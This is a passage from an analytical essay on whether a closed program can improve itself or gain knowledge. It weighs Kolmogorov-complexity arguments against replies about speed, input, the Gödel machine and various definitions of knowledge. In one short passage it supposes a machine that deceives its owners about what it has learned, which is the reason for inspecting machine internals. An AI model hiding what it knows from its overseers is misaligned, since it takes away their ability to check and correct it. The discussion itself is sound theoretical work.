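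In Wang's simulations, the number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the number of programs. Reddy describes runs with up to 2<sup>20</sup> programs, about a million. Once the list of programs is given, about 20 bits are enough to pick out any of them, so even a switch from the worst to the best changes the complexity by very little. However, the model calculates the scores by working backwards from the best program, so whoever sets up the scores already knows which program is best. The model shows that a chain of rewrites can search faster than a single program, but it doesn't show how a system could find out for itself what counts as better.

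Despite his proof, Yampolskiy concludes that the debate will probably remain open until someone finds an insurmountable obstacle or builds a working example. He adds that even a process with an upper limit could look like superintelligence to us today.

### Intelligence as prediction

The thread by @atroyn is the most explicit version of the argument, because it includes an attempt to prove the link between ability and complexity that the others leave out. As *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes it, the thread defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity. A more intelligent program p<sub>2</sub> predicts more of the world, so it has to express more of the world's complexity and must therefore be more complex than a less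 intelligent program p<sub>1</sub>. But p<sub>1</sub> can't output a program more complex than itself, so it can't output p<sub>2</sub>.

The post disputes the inference that a better predictor must be more complex. A predictor's complexity is the complexity of the rule that takes it from observations to predictions. An ideal reasoner can have a short rule, such as a universal prior (Solomonoff's assignment of probabilities, which favours explanations with short programs) plus some method of approximating it. A worse reasoner can be more complex, because it takes extra bits to describe which mistakes it makes in which cases.

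A commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first, p<sub>1</sub>, stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The second, p<sub>2</sub>, stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the strength of lunar gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program is simpler and predicts better. The commenter also imagines a predictor with several megabytes of false data built into it, which would become simpler and more accurate by deleting them. A closed program able to spot the errors could do this by itself, and the theorems don't rule this out, since they limit only increases in complexity.

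Another reply uses the universal interpreter, a program that can run any other program it receives as data. Its complexity is fixed and fairly small, yet with suitable data it can behave like a program of any complexity, so the complexity of the code alone doesn't limit what a computer can do. But a closed program must have all its data at the start. The reply therefore works against @atroyn, who doesn't restrict the argument to closed programs, but not against Mahoney, who does.

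The same goes for the objection that the argument would also rule out evolution or a child's learning. A child takes in information all the time. Mahoney himself estimated in June 2008 that a human brain learns about 10<sup>9</sup> bits of knowledge from a genome with only 10<sup>7</sup> bits. If those figures are roughly right, about 99 percent of what an adult knows comes from outside the genome, which a theorem about closed programs doesn't rule out. The argument would be wrong about the child if it were applied to systems that take input, so it has to be limited to closed programs, and then it doesn't apply to an AI system with a camera or an internet connection either.

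Another commenter restates the argument without the word "complexity", saying that a machine can only build machines it could also simulate, so building them seems pointless. But the machine it builds can run much faster than the simulation. The AlphaZero comparison from the same discussion is the clearest example.

Commenters also named the Gödel machine as a counterexample. This theoretical program, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. *Provably Optimal Self-Improvements* gives it a routine that searches for proofs and axioms that describe its hardware, its goal, its initial software and what is known about its environment. Everything a closed Gödel machine proves follows from what it contained at the start, so it stays within the logarithmic bound however often it rewrites itself. It would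 still get better at its goal whenever it found a suitable proof. Yampolskiy considers this kind of search infeasible in practice, and he may well be right, but that wouldn't make self-improvement impossible in principle.

### If the first program is already the shortest

Some of these replies depend on p<sub>1</sub> being wasteful. The thread seems to assume it isn't, since it calls p<sub>1</sub>'s complexity "the minimal expression of intelligence at that level". Commenters disagreed about whether this was a confusion or a deliberate assumption, so we will also consider the case where p<sub>1</sub> isn't wasteful.

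Suppose p<sub>1</sub> predicts with an error of at most 10 percent, and no simpler program does. If p<sub>2</sub> has an error of at most 5 percent, it also meets the 10 percent limit, so it can't be simpler than p<sub>1</sub>. The examples of the ball on the Moon and the false data no longer apply, because p<sub>1</sub> has no unnecessary complexity to remove. To this extent, the assumption justifies @atroyn's disputed step.

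The conclusion still doesn't follow. Even if p<sub>2</sub> is at least as complex as p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>1</sub> may be able to output it, because p<sub>1</sub> can output programs that are slightly more complex than itself. Whether it can depends on how many extra bits the better predictions require. If p<sub>1</sub> makes errors because it lacks a million bits of facts about the world, such as the names in a telephone directory, then p<sub>2</sub> needs about a million more bits and p<sub>1</sub> can't produce it without input. If p<sub>1</sub> makes errors because it hasn't worked out the consequences of what it contains, the difference in complexity may be tiny. In the AlphaZero example, a number the size of 10<sup>20</sup> would take at most about 79 bits to state even if it had no pattern, and 10<sup>20</sup> itself takes far fewer because it is a power of ten.

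So the replies about AlphaZero and a billion PCs still hold under the assumption. Replies about speed do too, because the assumption concerns how well p<sub>1</sub> predicts, not how long it takes. A shortest program may be extremely slow, and a faster program with the same predictions would be an improvement that this measure of intelligence doesn't capture. The replies about the interpreter and the child don't help here unless p<sub>1</sub> receives input, in which case the limit doesn't apply anyway.

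There are also good reasons to doubt the assumption. One commenter points out that the first self-improving program humans write is very unlikely to be the shortest at its level. Nobody could confirm that it was, since no program can calculate K. Even a shortest program might improve itself before making its predictions. For instance, it could be a compact learning procedure that internally builds a series of better and better predictors and prints only the last one's forecast.

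The link between prediction and complexity is partly right, however. A commenter cites Shane Legg's theorem that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be complex.

### The bootstrap fallacy

People had doubts about self-improving programs before anyone used Kolmogorov complexity to support those doubts. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes a dictum in AI and cognitive science, called the bootstrap fallacy, that it is a mistake to think a machine could improve itself without limit. The dictum was based on half a century of disappointing results. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and programs with a wider range had to have their "learning" programmed in. The best-known cases are AM and Eurisko, two discovery programs by Douglas Lenat that seemed to work well at first but then stopped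 making progress.

This argument rests on experience and uses none of the premises about information. According to Hall, the programs failed because each structure they found gave them more things to combine, and the number of combinations soon became too large to search. He also reports a more theoretical argument that every learning system needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some explanations over others. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower, so any system that learns fast enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn.

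Hall nevertheless concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible. Evolution faces the same growing search as AM and ought to have got stuck at single-celled life, but it didn't. He finds the scientific community the most convincing example. Individual scientists have fixed habits of thought and limited memories, but the community tries many biases and eventually finds one that suits the problem. Copies of a machine as intelligent as a human could in principle be organised in the same way.

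These examples count against the dictum as Hall states it, but not against Mahoney's narrower claim, because science and evolution constantly receive information from outside. Scientists do experiments, and evolution tests every organism against its surroundings. The failure of AM and Eurisko doesn't support the information argument. If a program stops because its search has become too large, a faster computer or a better search method can get it going again, but neither can supply missing facts.

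Hall tries to separate the speed of a mind from the limits of what it can learn. He imagines software with human ability that runs a thousand times faster than a human, so that it could read a book in a second and finish a college course in ten minutes. He admits that it is hard not to see such a system as strictly more powerful than a human, although only its speed differs.

### Von Neumann's threshold

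The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have held the opposite of Mahoney's view. In work published after his death, he argued that automata below a critical size can only build others less complex than themselves, while those above it can build others as complex or more so, and the process can become "explosive". Yampolskiy quotes this passage near the beginning of his longer 2015 paper and later cites the rule that a Turing machine can't output a more complex machine, but he doesn't compare the two.

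Von Neumann and the theorem don't conflict, because they use "complexity" in different senses. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes von Neumann's explanation that by "complication" he meant an ability, "the potentiality to do things". He wrote that he was concerned with how involved an object's purposive operations are, not how involved the object is. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much it takes to describe the object itself.

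If von Neumann had meant Kolmogorov complexity, his claim about explosive growth would be false for closed, deterministic automata, because their descendants stay within the logarithmic bound whether or not the first automaton is above the critical size. In his own sense of complexity, the claim can be true, because an automaton can build another that does far more but is hardly any harder to describe. Premises 2 and 3 together would rule this out, so anyone who accepts his claim for closed automata has to reject at least one of those premises.

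Von Neumann connected the threshold with self-reproduction. His self-reproducing automaton has two parts, a machine that builds things and a tape with a description of the machine. The machine uses the tape once as instructions for building a new machine and once as text to copy for the offspring, so the automaton can contain a complete description of itself without the description having to contain another description, and so on forever.

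Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to self-improving language models. They suggest that lasting improvement without outside help requires introspection, a system's capacity to simulate its own operations and use the result to change itself. The mathematical basis is Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that programs can be written with access to their own source code. They use it to construct a program that simulates its own code inside a virtual machine.

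Yampolskiy argues that a system would need all of its memory to model itself and would face an endless regress of self-models. The recursion theorem removes the regress for source code. It doesn't let a program find out what it will think before thinking it, because a step-by-step simulation generally takes at least as long as the original, so Yampolskiy's objection stands on that point.

Zhang and colleagues say at one point that the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing automaton could quantify von Neumann's threshold. Elsewhere they decline to assume that Kolmogorov complexity defines any such threshold for language models, and they define their own by whether a system can form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of the part to be improved. The second approach is the sensible one. In most programming languages, a program that prints its own source code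 takes only a few lines, so almost every system would pass a threshold measured by description length.

They judge that current language models show only "quasi-introspection", because the models have incomplete access to themselves and limited computational depth. They say this judgement is about the models' architecture and doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a given modification is an improvement, so even a system with full access to its own code would have no universal method for choosing its rewrites. It could still prove that particular rewrites are beneficial, as the Gödel machine is meant to do.

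A self-model is also not necessary for every kind of improvement. Organisms carry a description of themselves in their DNA, like von Neumann's tape, and they became more capable over billions of years although none of them could read it. But their surroundings determined which changes survived. The proposed introspection threshold concerns systems that must themselves choose which changes to keep.

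## Is knowledge the information a system contains, or the information it shares with the world?

Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, suggests four properties that a definition should capture. First, people can know only what is true. Someone may believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but can't know it, because it's false. Second, knowledge has a holder, so a fact that nobody has found out isn't knowledge yet. Third, it rests on reasons, so a lucky guess doesn't count. Fourth, people can act on it, as someone who knows the way to the station can walk there.

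The traditional definition covers the first three by equating knowledge with justified true belief. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published a paper with counterexamples. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins too. His belief was justified and true, but only luck made it true, so most philosophers agree that he didn't know it. Many have proposed a fourth condition, for example that the belief must not rest on a false premise or that it must come from a reliable process. Linda Zagzebski later gave a general method for constructing new counterexamples, by taking a justified belief that is false through bad luck and adding good luck that makes it true after all. No fourth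 condition has won general acceptance.

A measure of information can be useful without solving Gettier's problem. But a measure used to show that a program can't gain knowledge must rise when somebody plainly learns something, and must not rise when nobody learns anything.

### The information a system contains

The simplest proposal, that a system's knowledge is K of its memory, fails because it counts noise as knowledge. A hard drive full of coin flips has a higher K than an equally large drive full of scientific papers.

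Correcting mistakes can also lower K. A short program can print a table of all products from 1 × 1 to 1000 × 1000, which has a million entries. Suppose printing errors change the last digit of 1,000 entries chosen at random. A program that prints the faulty table has to specify which entries are wrong, which takes about 11,400 bits, and which of nine wrong digits each one has, which takes about 3,200 more. If K measures knowledge, correcting the table destroys about 14,600 bits of it.

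Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, asks what a description of the fundamental laws of physics gives its reader that a random string doesn't. He assumes that both have high complexity. That assumption probably understates the problem with using K to measure knowledge, because the known laws fit on a few pages, which have a lower K than a few seconds of recorded static.

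### The information a system shares with the world

Mutual information measures knowledge better than Kolmogorov complexity (K) does when a system contains noise. Let y be a long weather record. A drive full of unrelated coin flips shares almost no information with y, however high its own K is, while a drive with a copy of the record shares all the information in y.

Chloe Thompson, a commenter on Flint's post, proposed a version of this measure for single cases. If x is the thing to be known, such as the position of an object, and r is the state of a possible record of it, such as a map, then r contains

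K(x) − K(x|r)

bits of knowledge about x. She noted that this counts a dot that someone puts on a map at random and that happens to fall in the right place. She welcomed the result, because it lets us judge an inscription on a rock from space without knowing how it got there. It does mean that the measure counts lucky guesses, but only small ones. By Levin's result on random draws, the chance of gaining 20 bits by luck is about one in a million, and nobody will ever guess a whole atlas.

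A bigger problem is that mutual information barely distinguishes truth from falsehood. An encyclopaedia with "It is false that" in front of every sentence has practically the same mutual information with the world as the accurate original. Mutual information also doesn't require a knower. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice carry a great deal of information about past climates, but the ice doesn't know anything about them.

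### Dretske's account

Fred Dretske dealt with both difficulties in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. On his definition, a signal carries the information that a claim is true if the claim has a probability of 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that prior knowledge alone. Someone knows that the claim is true if this information causes or sustains their belief in it. Suppose a working fuel gauge can read "half full" only when the tank is half full. If the reading causes a driver to believe that the tank is half full, the driver knows that it is.

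Under this definition, only truths can be known, since the gauge can't carry the information that the tank is half full unless the tank is half full. The definition also requires a believer, which excludes the ice. In Gettier's example, it implies that Smith lacks knowledge, because his evidence didn't make his conclusion certain.

Dretske also saw that forming a belief usually means losing information. A photograph of a kitchen carries the information that there is a cup on the table, but mixed with the cup's colour, its shadow and everything else in view. To believe simply that there is a cup on the table, a viewer has to separate that fact from the rest. Only the viewer has knowledge, even though the photograph contains more information.

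Critics found the requirement of a probability of 1 too demanding, because any real gauge can fail. Dretske answered that a possible failure matters only if it is a relevant alternative in the circumstances. But this answer requires a way to decide which alternatives are relevant, and information theory doesn't provide one.

Lowering the threshold causes another problem. If a message passes along a chain of 100 people, and each repeats it correctly 99 percent of the time, then under a threshold of 99 percent each person gets the information about what the previous one said. But the chance that nobody alters the message is only about 37 percent.

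*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on honesty in AI systems, defines "knowability" much as Dretske defines information, requiring that an agent's observations put all the probability on the correct hypothesis. It adds a weaker notion, "guessability", for cases where the most likely answer is correct but not certain. Guessability isn't enough to make an honest agent's answers true, because the agent also needs a model of the world accurate enough to use its evidence properly.

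Another complaint is that Dretske's definition is circular, because it explains knowledge partly by what the receiver already knows. He replied that one can trace this prior knowledge back, step by step, to signals that needed none. His reply seems adequate, but the problem with mathematics, discussed at the end of this section, is harder to answer.

### Rocks, recorders and a sinking ship

Flint can't simply add belief to the definition. He wants to examine a machine's internals and tell what it has learned, for example whether a robot vacuum cleaner has built up an understanding of human psychology. Asking the machine won't work if it might be deceiving its owners. He therefore looks for a definition in terms of physics alone, which doesn't assume in advance that some part of the system is an agent. The definition also has to cover everything that exerts goal-directed influence over the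 future. He tries four definitions and rejects them all.

On the simplest definition, a region gains knowledge when it comes to look more like its surroundings. This fits a map drawn on paper but not a map stored in a computer's memory, which doesn't look like the coastline it represents.

Mutual information avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the map represents the coast. But it has another problem, which Flint illustrates with a rock orbiting the Earth. Light reflected from the Earth changes the rock's surface at the subatomic level, so the rock constantly gains information about human affairs. The same happens on a smaller scale when a computer with a camera searches a container for an object and stores the object's location. The light that reaches the camera also falls on the computer's metal case, so the case could end up with as much information about the object as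 the memory has.

How much information the case has about the object's location depends on what else we take as given. Light from everything else in the container also falls on the case, and heat disturbs its atoms. Without a record of these other influences, the case alone may contain very little information about where the object is. This weakens the example of the rock, but not that of Antarctic ice, whose record scientists can read.

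Self-knowledge is another awkward case for mutual information. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a diagram of its own processor is surely learning something about itself. But any object, even a rock, shares all of its information with itself from the start.

Flint's third definition counts information as knowledge only if it is in a "digital abstraction layer", a way of grouping a system's detailed physical states so that one can predict the next group from the current group alone. The zeros and ones in a computer are an example, because an engineer can predict what the computer will do next without knowing where each electron is. Faint traces of light on a rock don't form such a layer, so the rock's information no longer counts.

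But by this definition, a computer that records everything its camera sees has more knowledge than a person who forgets most of what they see and builds a usable model from it. Digital abstraction layers don't solve the problem of self-knowledge either. In the discussion of *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, a later post in the series, a reader pointed out that the detailed state of a computer completely determines its zeros and ones, so the information the two levels share is just the information in the zeros and ones, whatever they represent. This point was conceded in the reply.

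Under the last definition, which is based on behaviour, something gains knowledge when its actions become better adjusted to its particular environment. Flint's counterexample is a ship that sinks after its crew has mapped a coastline but before anyone can use the map. One commenter didn't see the problem, since the ship was acquiring information and then lost it. Flint wants to say the same, but a definition based on actions doesn't allow it, because no action ever depended on the map. The case matters to him in practice because he would want to know about the vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology before the machine used it.

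A commenter called duck_master replied that mutual information is "basically the right definition", at least for knowledge of the world, and that the supposed counterexamples are all forms of knowledge. On this view, what an object knows depends on the level at which we describe it. The rock knows about human affairs if we consider every particle, but if we consider only its large-scale features, it knows roughly which chemicals it is made of and how they came to be, and what its largest cracks are. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent on this definition. The answer was that an object lacks knowledge of any fact to which it has no relationship.

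The reply is consistent, but it doesn't capture what Flint means by knowledge, which must be both informative and ready for action. He would switch off a vacuum cleaner that had worked out how people think, but he would worry much less about one that had only stored videos of them, even if the videos contained everything needed to work it out. duck_master then proposed that knowledge is actionable when its representation is simple enough. Flint answered with the example of a piece of wood on which someone has carved the moon's position night after night. The carving is simpler than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics, but it lets its owner do far less.

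So Flint has a requirement but no measure that meets it. Mutual information still limits what a system can know, although sharing a great deal of information doesn't guarantee any knowledge. A system that shares no information with the weather, for example, can't know anything about tomorrow's rain except by luck, however well it reasons.

### An encyclopaedia without its key

Encryption shows how different sharing information can be from having access to it. Let y be a compressed encyclopaedia a billion bits long, with a complexity of about a billion bits. Its owner encrypts it by flipping a coin for each bit and reversing the bit if the coin lands heads. The record of the flips, r, is the key, and the encrypted file is c.

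Without the key, c looks like a billion coin flips. Each file has a complexity of about a billion bits, and so does the text, but describing c and y together takes about two billion. So

I(c:y) ≈ 1 billion + 1 billion − 2 billion = 0.

For someone who has the key, we need the conditional version, which *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) gives as

I(x:y|z) = K(x|z) + K(y|z) − K(x,y|z).

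Given the key r, one can compute the encyclopaedia y from the encrypted file c, and c from y, so describing both takes a billion bits, the same as describing either. The file therefore shares a billion bits with the encyclopaedia given the key and none without it. If the owner burns the key, the relevant mutual information is zero, which is sensible because the file has become useless.

Now suppose the owner instead uses an ordinary encryption program with a 256-bit key, and then loses the key. Given the encrypted file, those 256 bits and a short decryption program are enough to describe the whole encyclopaedia. The file therefore still shares about a billion bits with the encyclopaedia, less 256 and a constant. For a good cipher, no known method finds the key much faster than trying all 2<sup>256</sup> possibilities, which is infeasible. This file's mutual information with the encyclopaedia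 is therefore nearly the maximum, while the first encrypted file's is zero, even though both are equally useless to a reader.

With a 40-bit key, however, a computer that tests a million keys a second would need less than 13 days to try them all. It could identify the right one because only that key would produce readable text. The owner could then look up anything in the encyclopaedia, although the computer's memory would share hardly any more information with it than before.

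Thompson had hoped that K(x) − K(x|r) would measure how hard it is to use a record. She came to doubt her proposal when she realized that she had confused the length of a program with the work it takes to run it.

### Knowing as generalisation

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a different kind of criterion, in which knowing something means being able to answer an unlimited range of questions about it from a fixed store. The definition has three parts:

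- Two outputs o and o′ are independent if neither helps to describe the other, so that K(o|o′) is about K(o) and K(o′|o) is about K(o′).
- A system's intelligence density is log N / C, where N is the number of independent outputs it can give in response to different inputs and C is the length of its complete description, including its data.
- A system knows a domain if N grows without limit as the domain grows, while C stays fixed.

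Multiplication is Choi's main example. A table of all products of two one-digit numbers has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits, which gives a density of about 0.01. Extending the table to larger numbers takes more storage for each new product, so its density falls towards zero, and Choi classes it as memorisation. The school method needs the same small table plus roughly 100 bits of rules for carrying, about 800 bits in all. There are about 10<sup>2n</sup> pairs of n-digit numbers, so log N is about 6.6n and the density is 6.6n/800. This is about 8 for thousand-digit numbers and keeps rising as n grows.

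An electronic circuit that adds n-bit numbers falls in between. It needs about twice as many parts to handle numbers twice as long, so its density stays constant, and Choi concludes that it computes sums without knowing addition. A device that does know addition could therefore give the same answers as the circuit to every question within the circuit's range.

The measure gives sensible results for several of the earlier cases. A rock's responses are so predictable from one another that it scores almost zero. A camera that stores whatever it sees needs more memory for every new picture, so it counts as only memorising, which is the result Flint wanted.

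The sinking ship's map is a problem, however, because a map is also a store of separate facts, as is the encyclopaedia, whether or not its owner has the key. Someone who has memorised the capital of every country doesn't know any of them in Choi's sense, because there is no domain that could grow without limit. The criterion is about mastering a method, but most of what people call knowledge consists of particular facts.

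Choi's formal definition also leaves out truth. He describes a knowing system as one that can produce correct outputs, but he deliberately treats correctness as a separate question. A program that multiplies two numbers and then adds one gets every product wrong, yet it meets the definition because it has a short, fixed description and an unlimited range of independent outputs. A program that just repeats each question also meets it, because long random questions are independent of one another, and so are the program's "answers".

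Choi concedes that a source of true randomness also technically passes the test, and says that correctness has to exclude it. He introduces a measure called "contextuality" to account for correctness. It is the inverse of an output's conditional complexity given the outputs before it, so an output scores highly if its context makes it predictable, even if it is wrong. For example, after a hundred lines stating that two and two make five, another such line would score highly.

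One could repair the definition by requiring every answer to be correct. It would then be a reasonable account of what it takes to know arithmetic, but only because of a standard of correctness that comes from outside the theory.

### Which kinds of knowledge can't a closed program gain?

If a system's knowledge is the Kolmogorov complexity (K) of its memory, non-growth applies directly, and a closed program can increase its knowledge by only about the logarithm of its running time. But this definition also implies that a device that records coin flips knows more than a physicist, so we can learn little about knowledge from the result.

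Non-growth also covers mutual information. For Thompson's version, the proof takes one line. *Adaptive Multi-Head Finite-State Gamblers* (2026) lists among the basic properties of K that, for any computable function f,

K(τ|f(σ)) ≥ K(τ|σ) − O(1).

If σ is the record and τ is the thing to be known, processing the record can shorten the description of τ by at most a constant. (Levin's objection to this older formula concerns changes to τ, not to the record.) So if knowledge of the world is just shared information, a closed program can't gain any.

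On Dretske's account, processing a signal can't add information either, because if the processed signal makes a fact certain, the original signal already did. But knowledge also requires a belief, which can come after the information. Suppose that by Monday evening a detective has heard statements that leave only one possible culprit, and that she works this out on Tuesday without hearing anything new. She has the same information on both days, but she knows who did it only on Tuesday, when she comes to believe it. So if a closed program can have beliefs at all, it can gain knowledge in this sense.

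Building a model from stored recordings adds no observations, so it can't substantially raise the mutual information with the world. But a person with the model can do things that a person with only the recordings can't yet do, so mutual information seems to leave out whether knowledge is ready for action. Yampolskiy read a similar bound as a limit on knowledge, though that reading seems weaker.

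By Choi's definition, whether a program gains knowledge depends on whether we count answers it can produce only after more computation. A program might start with a small multiplication table, search for a short rule that fits it, and then use the rule to answer every later question. It goes from memorising to knowing, and its working description may even get shorter, which the theorems allow. But the definition ignores running time, so one could also say that the program knew multiplication from the start, because its original description was enough to produce every later answer. Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction has the same ambiguity about what a program "can" do.

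### Knowledge of mathematics

These ideas are clearest when there is an outside world to know about. In mathematics, there may be no outside object with many bits to share. Two strings can't share more information than either of them contains, up to small terms, and the table of the first million primes contains at most about 30 bits plus a constant. A beginner with a program for finding primes therefore shares nearly as much information with that table as someone who has it open on the desk. The truth or falsity of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, amounts to a bit or two, far less than the additive constant. Non-growth still holds in such cases, but it rules out almost nothing because there is so little shared information to gain.

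Some mathematical objects are exceptions. A list of which programs of up to 1,000 bits eventually halt has a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, and the sequence in Levin's work on Peano arithmetic is another example. A short closed program can gain at most a little information about either in any feasible time, so the theorem does restrict what it can know about them. Most questions that mathematicians ask don't involve objects like these.

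Dretske's definition fails for mathematics. A theorem has a probability of 1 before any signal arrives, so no signal can carry the information that it is true, and by his definition nobody could learn it. He meant the definition mainly for what people learn about particular things through perception, which leaves mathematical knowledge unexplained.

Even duck_master gave up mutual information at this point, and suggested judging abstract knowledge by how someone answers questions or places bets. By that test, duck_master had no idea in the morning what 384,384 × 20,201 was, but knew it was 7,764,941,184 after typing it into a calculator. The calculator is an outside source, but duck_master could have got the same result by long multiplication on paper.

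In *Towards a theory of epistemic information*, Mizzaro tries to describe this change by distinguishing actual from potential knowledge. A program that proves theorems has actual knowledge of those it has derived and potential knowledge of those it could still derive. Someone who can do arithmetic and knows that x + 1248 = 2726 potentially knows that x is 1478. When such an agent reasons without new input and forgets nothing, potential knowledge becomes actual knowledge and the total stays the same.

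Mizzaro presents this "knowledge conservation principle" as a postulate and doesn't derive it from the non-growth theorems, which it resembles. It also fits the theorem prover badly, because he measures the quantity of knowledge by counting the items in a finite collection. A theorem prover for arithmetic can derive infinitely many theorems, so there is no finite total to conserve. Even if we accept the principle, the program's actual knowledge grows with every theorem it proves.

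## Is knowledge the model that a reasoner has learned from its data?

Flint contrasts a vacuum cleaner that understands people with one that only stores videos of them. The contrast suggests that a reasoner's knowledge is the model it has extracted from its data, not the data themselves. Adriaans, in *The philosophy of learning*, similarly defines learning as the compression of data by an algorithm. Kepler's laws explain Tycho Brahe's records of the planets because anyone with the laws can write the records much more briefly. Adriaans makes an exception for memorizing a finite list of facts, which need not involve compression.

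Algorithmic information theory offers two ways to make this idea exact. Kolmogorov proposed splitting the shortest description of the data into a model and the remaining details. Solomonoff's theory describes a predictor that considers every possible program at once instead of choosing one model. The predictor's state represents what it has learned.

### A model and the remaining details

Suppose someone flips a biased coin 10,000 times and gets 3,000 heads. Writing out the sequence takes 10,000 bits. A two-part code is shorter. It first gives a model, here "3,000 heads", and then the details the model leaves open. There are 10,001 possible counts, so stating the count takes about 13 bits. There are about 2<sup>8,806</sup> sequences with exactly 3,000 heads, so picking out the one that occurred takes about 8,806 more. The whole code takes about 8,819 bits, plus a fixed decoding routine and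 a few bits for the number of flips.

The count helps predict the next 10,000 flips, but the details don't. Yet the length of the code doesn't show where the model should end, because the total would still be about 8,819 bits if the "model" contained the whole sequence and left no details.

Kolmogorov's structure function shows where to draw the line. It treats a model as a finite set S of strings, and K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S. For a string x and a budget of α bits, the function is

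h<sub>x</sub>(α) = min { log |S| : x is in S and K(S) ≤ α },

where |S| is the number of strings in S. It gives the number of bits of detail that remain after choosing the best model within the budget. If the coin flips have no pattern beyond the number of heads, the values are roughly these:

| Bits for the model | Best model | Bits of detail left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all sequences of 10,000 flips | 10,000 |
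| 13 | all sequences with 3,000 heads | 8,806 |
| 1,013 | a small part of that set, picked out by 1,000 further bits | 7,806 |
| 8,819 | the sequence itself | 0 |

The first 13 bits of the model save 1,194 bits of detail. Each bit added after that saves only one, because it just copies a detail into the model.

Grünwald and Vitányi therefore identify the meaningful information in a string with the simplest model whose two-part code is no longer than the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Sophistication is the length of that model. In practice the definition has to allow the code a few extra bits, called the slack c:

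soph<sub>c</sub>(x) = min { K(S) : x is in S and K(S) + log |S| ≤ K(x) + c }.

The biased coin's record has a sophistication of about 13 bits. A record of a million fair flips has almost none, since no model improves on "any string of this length". Measuring knowledge by sophistication instead of K therefore leaves out noise. The sophistication of the first million digits of π is at most about the length of the short program that prints them.

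### Can a program increase sophistication?

If knowledge is sophistication, then unlike K, it does not obey a non-growth law. An example shows this and also how much sophistication depends on the slack.

Consider all models of at most 990,000 bits whose two-part code is less than a million bits in total. Such a model of k bits has at most 2<sup>999,999−k</sup> members. The sum of 2<sup>−k</sup> over all programs whose end the machine can detect is at most 1, so together these models contain at most half of all million-bit strings. Let x be the first million-bit string that none of them contains.

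Anyone who knows how many programs of up to 990,000 bits eventually halt can find x. They can run all the programs side by side until that many have halted, list the models they print and look for the first missing string. Stating the number of halting programs takes about 990,000 bits, so K(x) is at most about that. K(x) can't be much less, because then the set containing only x would be one of the models.

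With a slack of 9,000 bits, a two-part code for x can be up to about 999,000 bits long. No model of 990,000 bits or less gives a code that short, so the sophistication of x is more than 990,000 bits. With a slack of 11,000 bits, the model "any million-bit string" gives a short enough code, and the sophistication falls to about 30 bits plus a constant. So a small change in the slack can reclassify nearly the whole string from structure to noise.

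Let p be the shortest program for x. It is about 990,000 bits long and can't be compressed further, so it looks like a record of fair coin flips. With a slack of 9,000 bits, its sophistication is only about 30 bits plus a constant. But running p produces x, which has a sophistication of more than 990,000 bits at the same slack. A closed program can thus print something far more sophisticated than itself. The only limit is that the output's sophistication can't exceed its K, and therefore the program's length, by more than a constant.

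But no real computer could do this. Suppose that p finished within some number of steps that can be stated in a few hundred bits. Then "everything that programs of this length print within that time" would be a short model for x, and we have just seen that x has none. So p must run for more steps than any number that can be stated in a few hundred bits. Some of those numbers are far greater than 2<sup>118</sup>, the number of steps a very fast computer could take in ten billion years.

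The same reasoning shows that sophistication is a flawed measure of knowledge. Take an encyclopaedia whose shortest program has a billion bits and finishes within 2<sup>118</sup> steps. The set of everything that billion-bit programs print within 2<sup>118</sup> steps is a model for it, and takes only about 50 bits plus a constant to state. If the definition allows slightly more slack than that, the encyclopaedia's sophistication is at most about 50 bits plus a constant, and the measure treats nearly everything in the book as noise. This happens because the definition doesn't limit how long it takes to list a model's members. Epiplexity, a 2026 measure for observers with limited computing time, does limit it.

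### What the data contain and what the reasoner has learned

Sophistication is also a property of the data, regardless of who has them. Brahe's tables were as sophisticated when he died in 1601 as when Kepler published his first two laws in 1609, but astronomers knew more about planetary motion in 1609. Measuring what Kepler learned requires comparing the models he could use before and after he studied the tables.

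By that measure, a closed program can learn. It might start with the 10,000 coin flips in memory, count the heads, and replace the quoted sequence with the two-part code. It has then gained a model for predicting further flips. This doesn't contradict the non-growth theorems, because the sequence already had a short description before the program found it.

In *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge*, Daniele Fanelli (2019) proposes a measure that takes the reasoner's theory into account. He assumes that knowledge is compression. In outline, his K function (which is not Kolmogorov complexity) is the number of bits that a theory and its inputs save in describing some observations, divided by the total number of bits in the observations, the inputs and the theory.

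For example, suppose it rains on half of all days, at random, and someone predicts rain from a barometer that reads either "high" or "low". A record of rain over 1,000 days contains 1,000 bits, and the barometer readings contain another 1,000. If the rule "low pressure means rain" is right nine times out of ten and takes 100 bits to state, it leaves about 469 bits of the rain record unexplained and explains the other 531. The K function is then 531/2,100, or about 0.25. A theory scores higher if it explains more, needs fewer measurements or is shorter.

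This measure doesn't count noise as knowledge, and it rises when someone works out a better theory from the same observations, so a closed program could increase it. Fanelli applies it to the proof of Fermat's last theorem, where there is nothing to observe. But the score depends on what one chooses to explain and how one encodes the theory, so using it to compare the knowledge in two sciences requires many decisions that the formula doesn't specify.

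### A predictor that considers every program

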